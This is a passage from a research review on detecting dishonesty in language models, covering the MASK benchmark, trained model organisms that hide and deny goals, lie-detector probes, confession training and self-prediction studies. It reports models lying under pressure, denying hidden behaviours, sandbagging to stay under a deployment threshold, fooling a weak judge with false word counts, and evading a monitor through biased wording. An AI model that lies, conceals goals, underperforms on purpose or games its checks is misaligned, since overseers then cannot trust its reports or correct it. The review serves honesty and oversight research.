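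The smaller model revealed 26% of the facts over ten ordinary responses to each question, and 73% after honesty training. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from the model. The first two techniques also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, whose honesty scores had been below 30 out of 100. No technique removed all the false answers.

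Some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship without making the model more honest in general, since ordinary chat examples in the prompt also helped, even when they had nothing to do with truthfulness. The distinction matters little to an investigator who wants the facts, but methods that work on censored topics may not work when a model withholds information for other reasons.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether they could detect a false answer after the model had given it. The best simple method was to show the answer to the same model as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. They also trained a probe on unrelated statements. The model processed each statement twice, once after an instruction to give accurate information and once after an instruction to give false information.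 The probe was about as good as the simple method for the smaller model and somewhat worse for the larger one. These comparisons left out ambiguous answers, so all the methods would probably do worse in practice.

Asking the model directly whether its last answer contained inaccurate or biased statements was less reliable. Qwen3-32B often identified its false answers this way, but with more false alarms. The smaller model admitted to inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so its balanced accuracy was below 0.5. It could judge the same kind of answer well when the answer appeared to come from another model, so ignorance of the facts probably doesn't explain its failure to confess.

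### Beliefs under pressure

A model may also state a fact when asked neutrally and contradict it when it has an incentive to do so. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,500 cases to test for this behavior. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is meant to make someone accept it as true. For most cases, the test has three steps.

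1. Ask the model a neutral question three times, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. For yes-or-no facts, also ask two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
2. Put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement about the same fact, such as writing publicity for a client.
3. Have a language model judge extract the claim from each response, then compare the two claims. A contradiction counts as a lie.

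Comparing the model's statement with its own earlier answer, rather than with the truth, separates honesty from accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is inaccurate but not lying. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that present new evidence, since these might change the model's belief instead of inducing a lie. On a set of 150 cases, the automatic results agreed with their hand labels 86.4% of the time.

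In early 2025, rates of lying among ten prominent models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to be less honest. Those rates are now out of date for the best models. The top honesty scores on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which uses 500 unpublished cases, are about 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports scores of 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

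Honesty has not improved in every new model. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026) reports that two of seven newer models were much more honest than the old trend would predict, while most of the others still followed it. Anthropic found in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false.

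A model can also get a high honesty score while often being evasive. The score is 1 minus the rate of lying, so refusals, vague answers and cases without a stable belief count the same as telling the truth. If a model tells the truth in 40 cases out of 100, lies in 30 and does neither in the other 30, its score is 70%, although it lied in 43% of the cases where it made a clear claim. Scale Labs puts the share of evasions and missing beliefs at roughly 25 to 35%. The pressure prompts were also tried out on models from 2024, so newer models may handle them well and still give way to others.

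The "belief" in MASK is itself a self-report, which the benchmark accepts if the model gives it consistently under neutral questioning. MASK would therefore count a censored model as mistaken but honest if it gave the same false account of the Tiananmen protests under pressure and under neutral questioning. An easy way to look for such cases would be to have the model grade its neutral answer as if another model had written it, as Casademunt and colleagues did.

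## What models say about hidden goals and lies

MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, which is reasonable for subjects such as woolly mammoths. It doesn't work for hidden goals, because a model that conceals a goal under pressure will probably conceal it under neutral questioning too. To find out how accurate a model's denials of a hidden goal are, researchers need other evidence that the goal exists and that the model knows about it, and it is not clear that they can get it.

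### Lies, deception and denied goals

In most of this research, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that the model must know the statement is false in the same context in which it makes it. Unlike MASK, the study doesn't require an intention to mislead.

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. For example, a bluffing poker player bets high to make an opponent believe the player has a strong hand, and would bet differently if the opponent seemed certain to call. Strategic deception doesn't require lying, because true statements can also mislead.

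In conditioned deception, the misleading behavior is a learned or innate response to a cue. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden. Its owner wrongly concludes that it needs the toilet, but the dog may have no idea what the owner believes. One test is whether the dog keeps whining in the same way when the owner is plainly skeptical. If it does, conditioning is the more likely explanation.

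Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a model has a goal or belief to the extent that assuming so predicts its behavior. On this view, GPT-4.1 has the goal of booking American Airlines if that assumption predicts its choices across many situations, including unfamiliar ones. If it does have the goal, its denial is false, but the denial is a lie only if the model also believes it has the goal. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train an honest model that pursues a bad goal but isn't aware enough of the goal to report it.

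### The labeling argument

Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet properly test a detector of strategic deception. Scoring a detector requires labeled cases, and the labels depend on claims about belief and intent. These claims are hard to establish because misleading behavior may be a reflex, role-play or the result of a changed belief. A latent class model doesn't need labeled cases, but someone would still have to decide whether the class it finds is deception, which again requires claims about belief and intent.

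One of Smith and colleagues' examples shows how a model could evade a monitor by reflex. Other researchers rewarded a model for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

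Role-play is a problem for MASK itself. In one case, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that everything was secure. MASK would count this as a lie, but a novelist who writes such a scene deceives nobody. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. Being asked may have made the model more suspicious.

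A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and Gemini kept to that identity under most questioning. But after a MASK prompt, it nearly always returned to its real identity when invited to stop role-playing. The Qwen prompt therefore seems to have changed Gemini's belief about itself. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which makes it less likely that the model was just following instructions.

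Biologists face similar problems with animals, but they can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. A language model's beliefs and aims are both uncertain. In an ordinary conversation, its statements are also its only actions, so researchers have no other behavior to compare them with.

The argument is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether GPT-4.1 had been given a hidden objective. Knowing that an answer is false does not reliably show why the model gave it.

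### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem. They think all of them are useful, but that none solves it.

| Workaround | Attraction | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | These are easier to produce than strategic deception | Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs also make it unclear what the model believes |
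| Take labels from the chain of thought | A written plan to deceive leaves little doubt | Unwritten deception gets the label "honest", and future models may not write their plans down |
| Train a model organism with a chosen belief | Researchers know which belief they tried to instill | Training may change what the model does without changing what it believes |
| Study deception in ordinary use | Actions in long tasks can reveal beliefs | Each case has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings |
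| Train a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalizes | This has often worked in machine learning | Without secure cases, nobody can check whether it has worked |

Training a model organism not to confess also makes it harder for researchers to verify that the model still has the belief it is supposed to be hiding.

Labels can also be wrong simply because the official answer is wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked a public dataset that labels a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless phrasings. A model without safety refusals disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been correct answers.

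### Model organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues responded to the argument by trying to build better cases. They surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were meant to lie about. They then trained 13 model organisms of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models.

Seven of the 13 models have behaviors adapted from AuditBench, such as inventing citations about AI safety or uncritically praising users who appear to be Anthropic researchers. Four secretly assume the user is male or female. The other two deliberately underperform on mathematics questions in English. All 13 mention the hidden behavior in their reasoning and deny it in their answers.

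The procedure has four steps.

1. Write a system prompt that describes the behavior and tells the model to deny it.
2. Have the original model answer about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and have another model make small corrections.
3. Remove the prompt and train the model on the resulting transcripts, including the reasoning.
4. When testing detectors, discard any response whose reasoning shows no clear sign of the hidden belief.

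Cooney and colleagues also used indirect tests, which make the belief relevant without asking about it. For example, they asked the gender models to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained gender in 78% of these cases, and those built on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to treat the user as female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. On 94% of new problems, some disguised as hedge-fund interview puzzles, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

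This only partly answers the labeling argument. The original system prompt told the gender models to think explicitly about the user's gender, and the training transcripts contained that thinking, so a mention of gender in the reasoning may be another trained output. The indirect tests are better evidence of belief, but Cooney and colleagues ran them only on the gender and mathematics models. The evidence for the other seven models is their reasoning text. None of the checks establishes a motive for the denials, although the study's definition of lying doesn't require one.

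### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

The study tests four detectors. One uses GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, which reads the model's reasoning and answer, but not the system prompt, and gives a 0-to-10 rating of its confidence that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

Two of the others are probes. The fact-trained probe follows the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The follow-up probe reads activations as the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" Its training examples include models that lied and confessed and models that lied and denied it. Because an honest model and one that lied and denies it both answer no, the probe can't distinguish them by the answer alone.

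The last detector follows the possible lie with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. It records how much more likely the model is to answer yes than no to each one, and a classifier checks these values for a pattern typical of a model that has just lied.

For the prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They added one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. Across 31 models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and an index of general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

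This trend holds only loosely for the follow-up probe, which reached just 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the study. For the judge, part of the improvement may come from the choice of models. Its balanced accuracy was 0.5 to 0.6 on Llama 3.3 70B and the older Gemma models, which don't write separate reasoning for it to read, and above 0.9 on most of the reasoning models.

The detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the trained model organisms. The table gives medians.

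| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-trained probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fact-trained probe has an AUROC of 0.75, even though its balanced accuracy is close to chance. Its scores therefore contain some information about which answers are lies, but Cooney and colleagues set the cut-off on ordinary chat, and it is in the wrong place for these models. They also found that the code Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released wrongly set the cut-off from individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught on one role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

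Training does not explain the whole decline. When Cooney and colleagues gave the gender instructions in a prompt to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned, the fact-trained probe and the unrelated questions already performed at chance. These two methods apparently can't detect this kind of lie, whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so fine-tuning probably caused that probe's decline.

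The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained organisms was 0.82, but the design favored it. The test included a lie only if the model's reasoning showed a sign of the hidden belief, and the judge read that same reasoning. The 0.82 therefore doesn't measure how well the judge detects lies that leave no such sign.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge isn't the only source of this circularity. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that its makers have some way of detecting. They conclude that current detectors can't justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal, but they think detectors may still help as one of several auditing tools.

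### From one kind of lie to another

An obvious remedy is to train the model to recognize its own lies, using many varied examples. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program, tested this with Google's Gemma 3 models.

The dataset contains about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including false statements of fact, denials of ability, flattery and misleading explanations. If an answer under pressure contradicted the model's neutral answer, GPT-5 reviewed it with full information about the case. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% in cases where models defended their own earlier output. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator in 60 to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of lie, but the annotator had labeled only five or ten cases of each kind.

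The researchers then trained Gemma to say whether it had lied, using half the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the new kinds, barely better than asking an untrained model. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help.

Where detectors did transfer, the settings resembled each other on the surface. Detectors trained on models that denied an ability with ASCII text also detected deliberately weak chess play, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't detect lies in role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned what each setting looks like. Some of the labeled behavior may also be reflexes or changed beliefs, as would follow from Smith and colleagues' argument.

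Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to find out why it gave an answer. In one setting, a star marked a wrong multiple-choice option, and the model chose it and then justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the part of the computation that produces the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model isn't concealing anything. Training it to answer "yes, I lied" would then mean training it to report something it can't detect. They didn't test this explanation directly.

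Large models did well without special training, with Qwen3-235B reaching an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked to judge the transcripts. Models of all sizes were more accurate when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. Similarly, the censored models judged their own false answers more accurately when these seemed to come from another model. However, some of the transcripts contained an explicit instruction to lie, which makes the lie easy to spot for any model that can see the instruction.

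### Confessing to goals that aren't there

Studies of hidden goals tend to focus on denials, but a model can also admit to a goal it doesn't have. Measuring this failure of specificity requires asking a model without the goal the same questions. Cooney and colleagues did this with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, on which AuditBench and several other collections of model organisms are based.

| Topic of the questions | False admissions by Llama 3.3 70B | False admissions by other ordinary models |
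|---|---|---|
| Hidden objectives | 4 of 22 (18%) | Not reported |
| Deliberate underperformance | 3 of 11 (27%) | 6 of 11 for Llama 3.1 8B; none for Gemma 3 27B or two OpenAI models |
| Four AuditBench traits | 7 or 8 of 40 for each trait (17.5–20%) | 0 or 1 of 40 for two Qwen models |

The first row probably understates the problem. Cooney and colleagues count four false admissions but list five. Also, "yes" was the right answer to at least six of the 22 questions, such as whether the model had been trained to be helpful. Among the other 16, the rate of false admissions was 25% if there were four and 31% if there were five.

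The answers also depended on small differences in wording. Llama said that it had a "hidden objective" but not that it had a "secret objective".

Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the reward models used to score AI answers. In their published list, 11 questions were about traits that this version has and the ordinary Llama lacks. The trained version admitted to the trait on three of them, and the ordinary Llama falsely admitted to it on four. With so few questions, that difference is not meaningful. The trained model's statement that it has a hidden objective is true, but it is not evidence of one, because the ordinary model says the same.

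If hidden goals are rare, a false admission rate of 20% would make admissions nearly useless for screening. The Qwen models' much lower rates suggest that only some models have this problem, so an investigator needs to measure the false admission rate for the model in question, ideally on a copy from before the suspect training.

### Training models to admit things

Researchers can also try to make self-reports more accurate, as Li and colleagues do with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 factual questions, each with a true and a false answer, and made a short conversation for each answer, 770 in all. In each conversation, the assistant gives the answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

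None of the training examples mentioned hidden objectives, but when the trained model had one, it usually admitted it, even under strict orders to keep it confidential. The F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98 across the four tasks, and the model falsely claimed a hidden objective in 0 to 1% of cases. Li and colleagues also split each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of ten interrogations. They recovered 28 to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

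The model could still carry out its hidden objective and avoid detection by a monitor just as well. Its admissions were also about what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

Writing the start of a model's reply can have a similar effect without training. When Li and colleagues began Claude Sonnet 4's reply with a phrase such as "My secret objective is", it revealed every detail. When they also gave it a harmless decoy objective to offer instead, it mentioned the decoy in nearly every interrogation, and the recovery of true details fell by 40 to 48% on three of the four tasks. The trained GPT-4.1 offered its decoy in 10 to 32% of interrogations, and on three tasks it revealed as much as it had without the decoy.

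OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

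OpenAI reports that, in tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so it doesn't by itself show what share of its violations the model confessed. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of the cases, but 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

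In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to fool the judge by adding false word counts in brackets. But its confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly all of its violations.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the truth being easier to tell than a lie. Suppose a false confession would fool the judge half the time. If the judge accepts an honest one more often, because the model can point to the miscounted sentence, honesty earns a higher reward. This reasoning fits visible violations best. A hidden goal may leave nothing for the model to point to, so the judge might be unable to tell an honest account from a false one.

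### Access, willingness or habit

A model may admit to more after training because it has better access to the facts about itself, because it reports them more readily, or merely because it has learned to make admissions whether or not they are true.

Li and colleagues' results mostly concern a model's willingness to admit a hidden objective, since the objective was in its prompt. The low rate of false admissions is evidence against the model simply having learned a habit of admitting to things. So is an experiment with very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Much of the effect on hidden objectives remained when the admissions in the training data agreed with what the model believed, but most of it disappeared when they agreed with the correct answer instead.

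The trained model may also have become less obedient. When a user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, it followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Since the order to keep the objective confidential was in the system prompt, some of the admissions may reflect disobedience more than honesty. Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed to the admissions but was not the main cause. They also warn that the method may not work for goals that a model has acquired in training and can't put into words.

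Confessions from OpenAI's model may have improved because the model became more thorough. The company says that when the model failed to confess a violation, it was nearly always confused, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't noticed a mistake. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The confessions changed little when the model had done nothing wrong, but when it had, the trained model was more likely to state clearly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

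Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was an exception. In that test, the model had learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't mention its aim of staying below the limit, which is what matters most in an investigation of hidden goals.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tried to give models better access to their own hidden behaviors. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B to have hidden behaviors, such as answering in French after a certain code word, and then trained a small add-on for each copy. While the model answers questions about itself, the add-on pushes its activations toward a direction associated with the hidden behavior. That direction is the difference between the model's average activations on the data used to train the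 behavior and its average activations on neutral text.

The method found all seven behaviors to some degree. Averaged across these behaviors and a control model, at least one of five attempts gave a correct description for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for introspection adapters, an earlier method that uses one add-on for all models. The method described behaviors the model didn't have in 29% of responses, compared with 59% for the earlier method. These false descriptions may come partly from the training examples, which had the model continue replies that already admitted something unusual.

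Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested copies of the model saved at five points as it learned to switch to French. At the two earliest points, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report. Once the model had mostly acquired the behavior, more than half did. This suggests that the reports depend on what the model has learned and don't simply repeat its training data. But the investigator supplies the direction that brings the behavior into the report, so the method resembles steering more than introspection.

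The best evidence on habit comes from a simpler kind of admission, that an attempt at a problem failed. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models to combine four numbers into a target number. The models had already learned to report failed attempts, but this training rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 34 to 49% of problems and admitted 26 to 90% of its failures. The standard deviation was 3.9 times as large for the admission rate as for the solution rate.

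Random variation in training could produce such differences. In the most extreme of eight tests, Feng and colleagues continued training ten times from the same saved state, changing only the random sampling, and the resulting models' admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%. Models that had learned a polite phrase without any rule for when to use it were just as unstable, using it in anywhere from 0% to 90% of responses. When the researchers tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 runs.

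Inserting a paragraph break into the response also made the models admit failures more often and more consistently across runs. The examples that taught them to report failures had the same break before the report. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make admissions more consistent. In this format, the models apparently needed a cue to start the report more than evidence of failure. Feng and colleagues caution that a model that doesn't admit a mistake may still have failed to recognize it, and that reporting broke down at a different point in other tasks and formats.

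Admission rates also varied widely among models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, although the share of problems solved varied more at those sizes. So a developer who has measured how often one version of a model admits its failures can't assume the next version will have the same rate, even if the training procedure and benchmark scores are the same.

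## What models predict about their own behavior

A developer who wants to know how often a new version of a model admits its failures can rerun the tests. When a behavior is too expensive or dangerous to test, the developer might instead ask the model what it would do. A correct prediction may have little to do with that particular model, because AI assistants behave alike in many ways and models are trained on a great deal of text about them.

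### Accuracy about assistants and accuracy about oneself

Suppose a researcher measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user insists the answer is wrong. The researcher also asks the model to predict that rate, once for itself and once for AI assistants in general.

| Subject | Measured rate | Predicted for itself | Predicted for AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 10% | 0% | 10% |
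| History | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Law | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Philosophy | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Both sets of predictions correlate with the measured rates at 0.8. The model's predictions about itself are therefore fairly accurate, but they have no self-specific accuracy, because they don't predict its behavior better than a description of AI assistants in general would. This model gives in more often in law than in philosophy, which is the reverse of the general pattern, and it didn't predict that. If it had answered 5, 15, 35 and 25%, the correlation would have been 1. Its predictions about itself are also 10 points too low on average, which the correlation doesn't reflect.

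Accuracy is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Always saying "no" would score well if edits rarely changed the answer, so they measure the improvement over a simple rule based only on the overall rates. Current models do somewhat better than this rule but still make simple mistakes. In one arithmetic problem, a false statement added to the prompt changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, although the model had predicted no change. Beating the rule doesn't establish self-specific accuracy, since general knowledge of language models might be enough.

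### Predictions on nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar designed their study to separate the two kinds of accuracy. They used nine evaluations of behaviors such as demographic bias, giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking company policy as an airline agent. They tested twelve model configurations. Six were small or mid-size models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning off and with reasoning at a low setting. Each evaluation measures a rate under several conditions, such as different school subjects. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, averaged over models and evaluations.

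| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions, asked about itself | +0.19 |
| The same measured rates, read by another model | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
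| Exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of the other models | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking models about themselves did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within chance. The +0.35 is weaker evidence against the self-reports than it looks, because averaging several models' answers cancels random errors that remain in a single model's answers. It is fairer to compare each model's answers with every model's behavior. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behavior of the other models.

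After accounting for how the other models behaved, predictions based on the exact items still correlated weakly with behavior (+0.12), mostly on demographic bias and pushback. This could be self-knowledge, or the models may have noticed something in the items that the average of the others doesn't reflect. Larger models showed no clear improvement. Their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which does not rule out a modest gain.

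Noise in the measured rates also limits how high the correlations can be. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit, the noise ceiling, from the rates' reliability and dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5. Correlations for predictions from the exact items reached a median of 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains little of the shortfall.

It is also possible that there was little to know. If all models find the same subjects hard, no model can show that it knows itself in particular. The share of reliable variation that is specific to one model is estimated as

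model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average behavior / noise ceiling)²

A correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9 give a share of 0.56. The share was about 0.04 for accuracy on knowledge questions and about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. These are upper bounds, because a model may be unable to report some of its peculiarities.

The airline evaluation is thus the better test of self-knowledge. With the items shown, models' answers about themselves correlated with their own violations at +0.11, compared with −0.09 for their answers about AI agents in general. But other models' answers about themselves correlated more strongly with those violations, at +0.24, and each correlation rested on only seven conditions. The models also saw only the opening of a long interaction, so their poor predictions may reflect difficulty forecasting the conversation more than a lack of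 self-knowledge.

### A shift toward flattering answers

Asking a model about itself reliably changes the rates it predicts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description of the evaluation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for "you" than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On knowledge questions, where a high rate reflects well on the model, predictions were higher for "you". Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the claims they had fixed beforehand.

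Models seem to treat questions about themselves differently from questions about other AI agents. In an experiment that changed only the subject of the final question, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents. Models often stated a policy when asked about themselves, such as "I would not", but estimated a frequency when asked about others. Survey techniques for sensitive questions, such as list experiments, did not generally make the self-reports more accurate. In scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die, the models predicted rates that were 33 points too low on average, even though they had read all the material.

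Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking models about AI agents in general, which they consider as accurate as asking models about themselves and less biased. The average bias is smaller, but the typical error is not. When models predicted from descriptions, the mean absolute error was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for the general question. In an exam that awarded more points for a wrong option, models' predictions about AI agents were 31 points too high, while their predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low. An answer about AI agents in general is therefore a different estimate rather than a self-report corrected for flattery.

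### When models predict themselves better than others can

The claim that models have an advantage in predicting themselves goes back to Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict simple properties of their own short responses, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the prompt to check the answers. At first, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer.

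The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behavior and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. A difference in general ability can't explain both results. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

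Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about GPT-4o's own behavior. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its response internally and then identifies the property it was asked to predict.

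That explanation also fits the failures. The models did no better than the simple guess when asked to predict the sentiment of a movie review or the main character of a story they would write, perhaps because such responses are too long to work out in advance. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway Llama's answers. Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

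*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection from other researchers, who found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is no larger than expected from this similarity. The objection challenges the explanation for this advantage more than the advantage itself. If Llama predicts Llama best because it computes the same next word, its prediction still has self-specific accuracy, but that is no reason to think Llama is aware of how it arrives at the word.

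Studies with more realistic questions have mostly found no such advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behavior from ordinary prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the function's parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how such edits would affect their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other did. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama did, although one other pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one task.

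The best evidence on the other side concerns explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models decide cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each decision. Five other models then predicted the decision in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

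gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Gains ranged from 11 to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger, so the explanations contained information about the particular model. However, 5 to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

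These findings are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's, because a rate across many situations is harder for a model to know than a decision it has just made or one short response. Blandfort and Pawar tested this difference by giving four models training like Binder's. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its rates of behavior rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest, but have not tested, that training can teach a model to report its response to a prompt because it computes that response as it reads the prompt, whereas it never computes its rate over many prompts in one step.

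### Training changes what the model is predicting

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models directly on records of their own tendency to say yes. They measured this tendency as how much more often a model affirms a behavior when doing so requires answering "yes" than when it requires answering "no". Training on the measured rates made every model better at predicting this gap but also changed the gap, so even a model that had learned its record perfectly would be describing its behavior before the training.

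| Model | Correlation with behavior before training | Correlation with behavior after training | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

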